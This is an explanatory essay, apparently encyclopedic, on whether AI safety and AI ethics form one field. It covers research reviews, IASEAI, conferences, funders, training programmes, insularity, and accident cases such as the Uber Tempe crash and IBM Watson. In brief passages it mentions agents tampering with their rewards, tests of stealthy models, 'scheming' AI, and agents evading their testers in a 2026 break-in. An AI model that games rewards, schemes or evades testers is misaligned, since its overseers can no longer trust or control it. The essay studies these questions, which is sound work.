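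The comparison is less decisive than it seems. A community that always chose the most useful projects would almost inevitably do well, but researchers would not learn to choose that well by adopting a broad definition of safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also consider only the safety community. If its members ignore discrimination while an equally strong community of ethics researchers studies it, total harm need not rise. Their argument is strongest if money and political access go to whatever people call "safety". Some evidence suggests they do, since governments named summits and institutes after safety, and Britain's institute lost its stated role in work on bias when the government replaced that word in its name.

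Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, a researcher who reduces bias in a hiring program is doing AI safety and need not show that the work will prevent a catastrophe. They want such work to appear at the same conferences as research on catastrophic harm, and they want governments to consult both groups of researchers. They suggest that people who study deceptive AI learn from research on how misinformation spreads in society, and that people who study abusive language in chatbots follow mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a model performs internally. They also want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

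Even so, they do not place all of AI ethics within safety. They exclude questions about power and legitimacy, and they say accountability is mainly a matter of justice for people whom AI has already harmed. For example, improving the translator after police arrested the Palestinian man over a mistranslated post would be safety research. Working out what anyone owed him would not be, unless the researcher also hoped to prevent further arrests. Accountability is central to AI ethics, so on this definition the two fields overlap a great deal but are not one subject.

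### A review of published research

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, took a more practical approach and looked at what researchers already publish. On 1 November 2023, the day of Harris's speech, they finished searching two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, Web of Science and Scopus. They wanted papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained three things:

- a term for AI or machine learning
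- a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align"
- a word connected with some stage of an AI system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete"

The search produced 2,666 papers. The researchers found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, which let them include some important work that had not been peer reviewed. After reading titles and abstracts, and then full texts, they discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 papers, about one in seven.

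They sorted these papers by the risks addressed and found eight types. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training examples that make a program unreliable. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing how a neural network reaches its answers. The next groups dealt with badly specified systems, weak control over what a system does, unsafe exploration, deliberate attacks and changing conditions. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", included papers on agents that tamper with their own rewards. Papers directly about existential risk made up only part of this group.

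Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety continues the older work of making aircraft, medicines and power stations safe. They thought equating AI safety with existential risk could drive away researchers who doubt that risk, mislead the public and make sceptics resist sensible precautions. They still wanted people to study existential risk, but as one part of a wider field.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's choice of search terms strongly affects what their review can show. "Robust" is an ordinary word in statistics, and someone who writes about robust classification may never have thought of joining a field called AI safety. The review also leaves out most preprints and all of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, a limitation they acknowledge. It is therefore good evidence that researchers do a lot of work on AI safety without mentioning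 catastrophe, but poor evidence about the people who call themselves the AI safety community.

It is also weak evidence that safety and ethics are one subject, because the search terms did not include "fairness", "bias" or "discrimination". The search still found some papers on privacy and accountability, but a search for safety terms cannot measure how much of AI ethics those terms miss. The same two researchers did not directly compare the literatures of the two fields until 2026.

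### An association for safe and ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) tries to unite the two communities in one organisation. The association grew out of the Bletchley summit, according to the CDAC Network, an affiliated humanitarian body. Stuart Russell chaired a steering committee that first met in May 2024, and the association became a registered nonprofit that November. It now has more than 2,000 members, and its work covers community, research, policy and education.

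Its first conference took place at OECD headquarters in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* reports more than 40 talks, on subjects from safety engineering and alignment to disinformation and regulation. The association ended the meeting with a ten-point call to action, in which it asked for more public money for research, among other things.

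One of the talks, by Evi Micha, gave strong support for treating safety and ethics as one subject. It was about how developers train chatbots on human judgements. They show people two answers, ask which is better, and use many such choices to give every answer a score. A common formula for this is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which the chance that a person prefers an answer with score *a* to one with score *b* is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Scores of 3 and 1 therefore mean a 75% chance. But that figure could mean that everyone slightly prefers the first answer, or that three-quarters of people strongly prefer it and the rest strongly dislike it. Micha showed that the model violates basic principles of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences, and proposed new rules for the scoring. Alignment researchers need such rules to find out what people want, and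 ethics researchers need them to find out whether the system overrides a minority.

The second conference, at UNESCO House in Paris in February 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. One panel dealt with human rights and social norms, according to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*. The 58 items in the IASEAI proceedings include tests by Shah, Dafoe and others of whether advanced models can act stealthily, and a proposal for a treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Other items cover fairness in recommendation systems, bias in text and images, and whether AI companies live up to their environmental policies. Roytburg and Miller presented their call for unity at the conference, and in *Mind the Gap!* they describe IASEAI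 as "explicitly positioned at the intersection of safety, ethics, and alignment".

A shared programme lets people learn from one another, but it does not prove that they do. Someone can attend three days of talks on superintelligence and miss the one on recommendation systems.

### Priorities, money and independent checks

A definition that covers all harm may be too broad to help anyone decide what to work on. Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects. One will almost certainly prevent 1,000 wrongful refusals of welfare. The other might reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would prevent an expected 8,000 deaths. A sceptic who puts the reduction at one in ten billion would expect it to prevent less than one death. Both projects aim to reduce harm, so the definition does not help the funder choose between them.

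Supporters can reply that defining a field does not require ranking its problems. Medicine includes both acne and cancer, but its definition does not determine how much funding each receives. Similarly, Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the fear that research on catastrophe would lose out by arguing that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it did more to reduce harm. They suspect that it would not, but they offer no estimate. Their reply is sound, but funders would still face the disagreements over certainty, extremity and moral duty that Prunkl and Whittlestone described.

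Some people who work on present harms have a more practical worry, that in a merger the richer community would absorb the poorer one. The association's funding gives some grounds for this. The Future of Life Institute recommended $1.85 million in general support in *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), and another $1.95 million in a notice with the same title (2026). Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, puts extinction ahead of present harms. The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) also reported that the first conference "primarily convened those already committed to AI safety", though in context that remark contrasts the participants with opponents of regulation, not with ethics researchers.

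Other evidence supports bringing the two fields together. The association's council includes Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google's Ethical AI team, and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford has become an affiliate, although its director, Tasioulas, had complained that politicians were stretching the word "safety" too far. The association's name may have made that easier, since it keeps both words without implying that one includes the other. Separation has also given the less well-funded field little protection. When the British government removed bias from its institute's remit, it could say that other programmes were dealing with the problem.

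People in the two fields can also cooperate without merging them. *Bridging the gap*, a paper on AI policy, borrows from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. A rule that companies must report serious failures could be one such measure. One supporter may want evidence for people who have lost their benefits, and another may want early warning of systems that escape control. They don't have to agree on which matters more, or give up a conference or a budget. But this works only where their demands coincide, and it does not help a funder who has to choose between them.

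A further objection is that separate fields may catch different mistakes. If each of two reviews misses one dangerous fault in ten, and the misses are unrelated, a fault will get past both only one time in a hundred. If the reviewers share training and assumptions, they may both miss it almost one time in ten. For example, a safety reviewer could approve the speech recogniser that Amodei and colleagues proposed, while a fairness reviewer could reject it.

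The second review is useful only if its results reach the people who decide whether to release the product. Shared conferences would help with that without requiring anyone to give up their methods. The proposal to merge companies' ethics and safety teams is riskier, because one team under one manager might do only one review. But separate teams are not necessarily independent. Google's Ethical AI team had its own leaders, and an executive could still order one of them to withdraw a paper.

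## Conferences, funders and training programmes that kept the fields apart

A shared conference was tried as early as February 2018, when the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) first met in New Orleans with AI safety and AI ethics in one programme. The economist Jason Furman chaired a session on value alignment, followed immediately by one on bias and fairness. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists nothing else at those hours, so anyone who came for one subject could easily hear about the other. The sponsors included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Future of Life Institute and IBM. Stuart Russell sat on the programme committee with Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology. The conference opened with a public panel on superhuman intelligence, and a speaker from the American Civil Liberties Union later discussed civil rights.

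Most safety researchers published outside ethics venues. *Whose Safety?* sampled papers from 2020 to 2025, including 2,182 on safety. Only 63 of these (2.9%) appeared at the three ethics venues it covered, and the rest appeared at conferences on machine learning or language processing.

### From a fairness workshop to FAccT

The main ethics conference began as a one-day workshop at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held the workshop in Montreal on 12 December 2014, in response to a White House review of "big data". The review had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even if nobody meant them to, and had called for more technical experts to prevent such discrimination.

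NeurIPS's call, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, turned these worries into technical questions. The questions included how to remove discriminatory bias from a classifier while keeping it accurate, how to make a classifier easy to interpret, and how to test an existing one for compliance with a policy. Another was whether a classifier would stay accurate once the public knew what signals it used. For example, if a lender reveals that it favours people who pay their phone bills early, people who are bad at repaying loans may start paying theirs early too. A safety researcher would recognise this problem, in which a program relies on a measure that people can satisfy without having the quality it stands for.

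One workshop participant had left a job in 2011 to study these questions and knew of nobody else working on them at the time. By 2014 the workshop was full of computer scientists, according to mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). The workshop held its fifth meeting in July 2018. By then it had helped produce a separate conference, FAT*, which also drew on similar workshops about recommendation systems and language processing. FAT* (2018) announced more than 450 attendees for the first meeting, in February 2018 at New York University's law school. The meeting sold out, and the organisers accepted a quarter of the papers. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery in 2019 and took the name FAccT after its 2020 meeting, according to ACM FAccT (2018).

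The call for papers for the 2019 FAT* conference listed topics in fairness, accountability and transparency, from ways of measuring bias to audits of working systems. It included interpretability, which is now a large part of AI safety, but did not mention alignment, accidents or long-term risk. The organisers wrote that the list was "not meant to be all-inclusive" and invited people who were unsure whether their work fitted to ask.

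The organisers did more to attract researchers from other disciplines. They created a track for law, policy and humanistic criticism, and let researchers present a paper without publishing it in the proceedings. Computer scientists build careers on conference papers, but a law professor may need to publish the same work in a journal, which might reject a paper that has already been published. AIES had a similar rule. These arrangements made it practical for lawyers and social scientists to attend, and gave people who studied discrimination a reason to meet somewhere other than a machine learning conference.

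AIES also invited safety research by name. The call for its first meeting, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, listed "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI" beside fairness, law and the effects on jobs. The *Call for Papers* for 2019 added "Value alignment and AI safety". By contrast, the call for the October 2026 meeting, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, opens by describing AI as infrastructure that shapes government, work and social relations. That suggests a move towards studying society, though an opening paragraph is weak evidence of which papers the organisers would accept.

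### Safety workshops at machine learning conferences

The safety workshops began in 2016. Jacob Steinhardt, who had worked on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", circulated the call for the first in *ICML Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* (2016). The first workshop met in New York that June, and a second met at NIPS (now NeurIPS) in December. NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* asked when a system that had worked well would continue to do so, and gave self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as examples. The organisers wanted research on how systems can withstand attacks and changes in conditions, detect those changes and adapt to them, and let people monitor what the systems do.

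The organisers hoped to interest specialists in security, causal inference and human-robot interaction. They did not mention fairness or accountability, although a hospital program that fails on an unfamiliar group of patients would have suited the workshop well. The calls compare as follows:

| Meeting | Subjects in the call | Subjects not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness workshop, 2014 | Discrimination, interpretability, compliance | Alignment, long-term risk |
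| Reliability workshop, 2016 | Attacks, changed conditions, monitoring | Fairness, accountability |
| AIES, 2018 | Alignment, control, fairness, law, jobs | Attacks on AI systems |
| FAT*, 2019 | Fairness, accountability, transparency | Alignment, accidents, long-term risk |

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was one of the sponsors of the December workshop. CSER reported that 29 papers appeared there, and explained that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish. Safety researchers stayed at machine learning conferences because they wanted to persuade other machine learning researchers. The founders of FAT* looked beyond those conferences because they wanted to include lawyers and social scientists, who did not usually attend NIPS.

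At this stage neither group was strict about what belonged to its field. In its report on NIPS 2016, the Future of Life Institute counted a symposium on machine learning and the law as work on "near-term AI safety". Adrian Weller, a Cambridge researcher who helped organise the reliability workshop, also co-wrote a paper at the first AIES on finding news posts that people of different political views agree about. AAAI, which runs one of the large general AI conferences, invited papers on ethics, safety and trustworthiness for a single symposium in spring 2018, on either short-term or long-term effects.

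Regular safety workshops started in 2019 at AAAI's main conference and at IJCAI, another general AI conference, but they did not grow into a counterpart to FAccT. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) noted that AI safety still had no independent conference. In 2025, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that there was still no peer-reviewed conference exclusively for AI safety. They could take ethics papers from conference proceedings, but for safety papers they had to extend their earlier review with work from a list of 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. Much of the newest safety research first appears as preprints (papers posted online before peer review) or as posts on LessWrong.

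### The first grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million, and it used part of the money for a grant competition. Almost 300 teams applied, and Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that 37 of them would share about $7 million over three years. The foundation Open Philanthropy, closely linked to effective altruism, had contributed $1,186,000.

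The stated purpose of the grants was to make AI "robust and beneficial", and the winners worked in law, policy and economics as well as computer science. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a centre for AI policy led by Bostrom. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) describes other projects, on inferring people's preferences from their body language and on keeping robots and weapons under human control. One team wanted to build a system that could explain its decisions, which was also an aim of the fairness workshop. Among the smaller awards, Grace's *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) reports $49,310 for her forecasting project, enough to keep a part-time researcher for another year.

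This purpose did not rule out research on discrimination, but the funders were trying to build a particular field. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* called the competition "an important step in the development of the nascent field of AI safety research". Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition, later joined Open Philanthropy as its programme officer for risks from advanced AI. The foundation then made much larger grants, including about $5.5 million in 2016 to start Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

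AI ethics also received founding money. In January 2017 a group of donors that included the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman set up the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund with $27 million. It aimed to bring social scientists, lawyers and humanities scholars into the development of AI, and its main recipients were the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The Future of Life Institute's first awards had gone to different kinds of people in different places and totalled just over a quarter as much, so a shortage of early money cannot by itself explain why AI ethics developed separately.

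Some people still saw a single movement. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) discusses the Puerto Rico conference, the Berkeley centre and the AI Now Institute under one heading, "Ethics and safety".

### How people become AI safety researchers

A newcomer to AI safety can now train, find work and win grants without going through a university department. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, recommends MATS and SPAR, two programmes that pair beginners with mentors for a first research project. It also lists institutes with long fellowships, a conference on the mathematics of alignment, and grantmakers. Someone who wants to work on alignment could benefit from all of these without ever meeting anyone from FAccT.

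In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four Princeton colleagues studied how the AI safety community recruits people and forms its beliefs. An epistemic culture is a group's way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says they started with the FTX Future Fund, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, and looked at who was doing safety work. They also examined 80,000 Hours, a careers service that grew out of effective altruism.

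**Career advice.** 80,000 Hours taught readers to compare problems by their importance, how much progress was possible, and how few people were already working on them. As Ahmed recalls the early advice, plenty of people worked on AI ethics and almost nobody worked on existential risk. A student could therefore choose safety without thinking ethics unimportant. The advice was still boundary-work, because it defined safety by what ethics researchers were not doing. Ahmed objects that so much money now goes into safety that it is no longer neglected.

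Social ties to effective altruism can form early. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine, describes students who attended summer camps linked to the movement, joined university clubs, and came to see AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

Members of the community also try to predict when advanced AI will arrive, and their methods can give very different dates. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with safety researchers, cites an AI Impacts survey whose median estimate for human-level AI was 2047. The median among 154 forecasters on the website Metaculus was 2031. A student who believes the earlier date has less time for a conventional doctorate and so more reason to apply to MATS.

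Much of the research that Ahmed's team looked at appeared on forums without peer review. Ahmed says a sense of urgency led people to build on one another's work quickly. Errors can then spread as fast as good ideas if readers share the writer's assumptions.

**Prize competitions.** The Future Fund (2022) offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its basic assumptions about AI. After the fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's company, Open Philanthropy held a similar contest and divided $225,000 among six entries, according to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Funders rarely pay people to prove them wrong, and these prizes are evidence against the idea that the community refuses to hear criticism. But the funders chose the questions, which concerned the arrival of advanced AI and the chance of losing control of it. An entrant who thought discrimination mattered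 more would have had to argue that in answer to those questions.

Ahmed and colleagues explain convincingly how the parts support each other. A forecast makes the problem look urgent, a careers adviser directs students to it, and a prize or grant pays them to write about it. Their method is less suited to showing how typical this is. They started with a charity run by effective altruists, so they were likely to find people connected to effective altruism, and many safety papers come from engineers with no such connection. They also did not study AI ethics in the same way, so they cannot show that its members are less close-knit. Ahmed reports that most of the people she interviewed were earnest, and that some did not consider themselves effective altruists.

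Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. She also said that some professors who took Future Fund money treated it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. Scientists are expected to disclose funding from tobacco companies, and readers of safety research have the same reason to want to know who funded it.

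### The debate about insularity

Many people inside AI safety share some of these concerns. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, about the mistakes their movement had made. One of the most common criticisms was that it was "too insular", although the experts reached no consensus and were not a representative sample. In *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an effective altruist complains about a retreat where almost every conversation was about technical AI safety or AI policy. Gebru (2022), writing from outside AI safety, argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* that effective altruists were driving the research agenda for AI as a whole.

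The fullest recent criticism, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, describes researchers, funders and AI company staff who live in the same few cities, share offices and often date or marry one another. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so the magazine was criticising a community it belongs to.

The researchers it quotes mostly defend themselves on grounds of speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is too long when models change so quickly. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, finds it much easier to work with someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. When David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at machine learning conferences, they said that the people they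 wanted to reach were already their colleagues, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

Speed is a fair defence of preprints, which most machine learning researchers use anyway, but it does not explain why the readers should come from such a small circle. A preprint can reach a sociologist or a linguist as quickly as a friend. The harm is visible in mechanistic interpretability, where language-processing researchers complain that newcomers from AI safety do not engage with existing work and so rediscover old methods. Other critics compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with experiments of fifty years ago in which hopeful researchers read too much into the signs that apes made. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents can evade their testers, but not that researchers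 had interpreted the earlier scheming experiments correctly.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts Ahmed and colleagues' warning that everyone in the community may come to think alike, but objects that they set no minimum standards for good research. It proposes a code that would require researchers to share their materials, document their claims and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems. This would let outsiders check a result without knowing the person who produced it. The code would have less effect on what researchers choose to study, and would not lead anyone to switch from scheming to welfare decisions.

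### Exclusion and specialisation

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish researchers who refuse to engage with the other field from those who politely divide the work, with one group taking fairness and the other alignment. The results can look identical, because in both cases people attend different meetings and stop reading one another's papers. Telling refusal from a polite division of work requires knowing who tried to work across the two fields and what happened to them.

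The evidence suggests that the fields separated at conferences mainly through specialisation. None of the calls for papers in the table excluded the other field's subjects, and AIES invited both. Few safety papers appeared at ethics venues, perhaps because safety researchers submitted few or because reviewers rejected them. The first explanation is more likely, since a machine learning researcher gains more from a paper at NeurIPS, but confirming it would require the submission records.

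There is some direct evidence of gatekeeping, though it does not concern safety research. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue that included Ahmed's study, had looked for papers about power in AI that other venues had rejected. Metcalf told Hendrix that many earlier reviewers had in effect told authors not to "name power", or had found a paper too negative about the community, and he thought this happened even at interdisciplinary computing conferences. Because the editors sought out such cases, their collection cannot show how common they are, and some reviewers may have had sound objections. But if critics of the industry could not publish at mainstream venues, they had a reason to form their own, and that part of the separation was not voluntary.

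The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, openly restricts its membership. New members must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators do not consider a job in alignment enough. This rule would keep out most ethics researchers, but it is poor evidence of hostility to ethics because it also keeps out professors of machine learning.

Funders can separate two fields without rejecting anyone from either. If a foundation pays for mentors, fellowships and prizes in alignment, students who might have worked on both subjects will learn only alignment, and will later choose the next students. According to Transformer, MATS received about 20 times as many applications as it had three years earlier, so even small preferences in its selection could affect many careers. This is still specialisation, but donors planned it and could have paid for joint training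 instead.

Researchers could measure how much reviewers and funders add to the separation by sending panels the same proposal with two different introductions, one about discrimination and one about loss of control, and comparing the scores. An easier check would be to read the rejected proposals from the 2015 competition to see whether anyone had asked for money to study discrimination, and what the reviewers thought of it.

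## Whether accidents can be studied apart from people and organisations

Separate conferences would do little damage if each field could explain its own failures without the other. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined accidents in a way that places the cause in the objective function, the training or the code, which suggests that safety researchers largely can. Critics accept that such faults exist but doubt that anyone can separate them from decisions about staffing, supervision and sales without leaving out the most important causes. The dispute is therefore over both whether the definition identifies a real technical problem and how much harm solving it would prevent.

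Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared the 2016 classification with failures of real products. They wrote the paper for a 2020 workshop while at the AI Now Institute. They looked for a case to fit each technical problem, so their cases can show what the classification omits but not how often the omission matters. They also described the official findings loosely, which weakens their argument because it relies on the causes that investigators named.

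### The death in Tempe

The Uber crash that Zwetsloot and Dafoe discussed took place in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Raji and Dobbe class it as a failure of safe exploration, because Uber was using public roads to collect data for its software. The fit is loose, since a robot that explores tries new actions to see what happens, and there is no sign that the car was doing so when it hit her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

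| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
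| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it never calculated that she was crossing. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. The car then began to slow only gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision, and it hit her at 39 mph.

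The operator in the driver's seat was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and about five months earlier the company had cut the crew from two people to one. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had blamed competitive pressure for Uber's braking decisions, but investigators recorded radar interference and false alarms as the reasons.

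The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Uber crash as the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. Raji and Dobbe write that it declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause, but the NTSB treated that culture as the source of three contributing factors: poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and no effective remedy for "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. But all its recommendations went to institutions, which supports Raji and Dobbe's view of where to look for remedies.

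The software still mattered. Uber reran the crash in simulation with a version from six months later, which identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The test was generous because the company knew exactly what the new version had to avoid. Thatcham Research, a British research centre, tested an ordinary Volvo of the same model on a closed course with a crash dummy and a bicycle. Using its factory brake, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Better software, the factory brake or an attentive operator might each have saved her life.

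### The Tesla crash in Florida

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a truck turning across its path, and the Tesla's driver died. Raji and Dobbe connect the case with safe interruptibility, which means designing a system so that a person can always stop it. The Tesla met that standard, since its driver could have braked at any moment, but a technical description of the override leaves out whether the person is ready to use it.

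Raji and Dobbe describe a "bewildered and terrified driver" who could not act in time, but investigators found no sign that he knew he was about to crash. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. During the 37 minutes Autopilot was on, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds.

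The NTSB found that the crash was probably caused by the truck driver's failure to yield, which Raji and Dobbe omit, and by the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor. Tesla's manual advised drivers to use the system only on limited-access highways, but the car allowed it on other roads even though it had the data to tell them apart. Tesla monitored attention by measuring force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply without watching the road.

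The crash hardly fits the 2016 definition, because the car worked as Tesla had designed it, and Tesla had not designed it to detect crossing traffic. Federal regulators asked a dozen manufacturers about their emergency brakes, and none reported having designed one for that purpose. The regulators found no defect in the Tesla. The NTSB looked beyond defects and asked carmakers to prevent drivers from using driver-assistance systems in conditions they were not designed for. In 2019 another Tesla driver died under a truck in a similar crash at Delray Beach, Florida, and the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to impose such limits among the contributing causes.

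### IBM Watson in oncology

Raji and Dobbe illustrate scalable oversight with the Oncology Expert Advisor, a system built on IBM's Watson, on which the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million. In cancer care, the real objective is for patients to live longer and better, but doctors may need years to find out whether a treatment achieved this, so designers train systems on a substitute objective. Raji and Dobbe write that because privacy law kept the Advisor from using patient records, it learned from guidelines and journals and could not adapt when a new drug changed lung cancer treatment.

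The evidence for this account is thin. It cites a University of Texas audit for the finding that IBM's Watson system at MD Anderson fell short of good medicine. But the audit covered contracts and procurement, and the auditors said it was not an opinion on the system's "scientific basis or functional capabilities", the technology magazine CIO reported. IBM maintained that the system agreed with experts 90% of the time, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. The project's leader, Lynda Chin, told the health news site STAT that her team did work with patient records. Abbreviations and errors in the records were a serious obstacle, and the lack of data from enough patients at enough hospitals was a worse one. STAT's investigation, which Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found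 that the project collapsed amid allegations of overspending, delays and mismanagement. Those are organisational failures, and they do not show that the system's advice was bad.

A separate product, Watson for Oncology, is a better example of the same problem. IBM sold it to dozens of hospitals and had doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, train it on the treatments they preferred rather than on whether patients survived. At one session, three specialists had to rank treatments for bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, with little evidence to guide them. A Danish hospital found that Watson's recommendations matched those of its doctors only about a third of the time, and did not buy the product. Elsewhere, agreement reached 96% for some cancers.

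"Scalable oversight" describes the gap between what doctors prefer and what helps patients, but it does not explain why a hospital in another country should adopt the preferences of doctors in New York, or why no independent study had tested the product before hospitals used it. Scientific American quotes a South Korean researcher who pointed out that regulators required no clinical trial and that a disappointing one would have hurt IBM. Fortune (2018) later reported on documents containing "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations that the product made after being trained on hypothetical patients. According to Advisory Board (2018), IBM disputed the account, and Memorial Sloan Kettering said the bad advice had arisen in testing and had not reached patients.

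Raji and Dobbe also discuss a harm that was not accidental. Netflix ran a contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over the exposure of their private records. A definition based on whether results match the designer's intentions excludes harms that the designer foresaw and accepted. It also excludes harms done while building a system, such as the distress of badly paid workers who label violent images.

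### Safety as a property of the whole system

Engineers faced this problem long before self-driving cars existed. System safety engineering grew out of American missile programmes in the 1950s, and its best-known modern text is Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Leveson treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs, their sensors produced a brief false signal, which is normal for such sensors. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed even though every part, as in the Tesla, had worked as designed.

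Leveson therefore looks for failures of control. At each level of a system, someone or something is supposed to keep the level below within safe limits, and an analyst asks how that control could fail. A necessary action may not be taken, or an action may be dangerous, come at the wrong time, stop too soon or last too long. In Tempe the braking came too late, supervisors seldom corrected inattentive operators, and Arizona had no procedure for reviewing a company's safety plans before testing began. The method treats all three as failures of control, so an analyst does not have to decide first whether the crash was technical or organisational.

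It also shows why improving one part may achieve less than expected. For a supervised car,

P(collision) = P(software fails) × P(operator misses the failure, given that it occurs).

Suppose the software fails in one dangerous encounter in 1,000 and the operator misses one failure in ten. A failure then goes uncaught in one encounter in 10,000. If engineers make the software ten times more reliable, the operator may grow complacent and miss half the failures, so the risk falls only to one in 20,000. These figures are invented, but the research that the NTSB reviewed found that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails.

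Engineers in this tradition think "safe" means little until someone has specified the system, its use and the losses to prevent, so they object to how both AI fields use the word. Safety researchers may call a model safe because it does what its developers intend. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* criticises this confusion of requirements with safety. People in AI ethics may put fairness or human rights under "safety" without saying what hazard leads to what loss. Fearnley and Habli's account of concept creep covers both habits.

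The discipline's methods work best when people agree on which losses to prevent, as they do about crashes. An analyst can add wrongful refusals of welfare to the list of losses, but the methods do not determine who writes the list. A general-purpose chatbot's hazards are also harder to list than those of a car on an 11-mile test route.

### Who decides, and what to test

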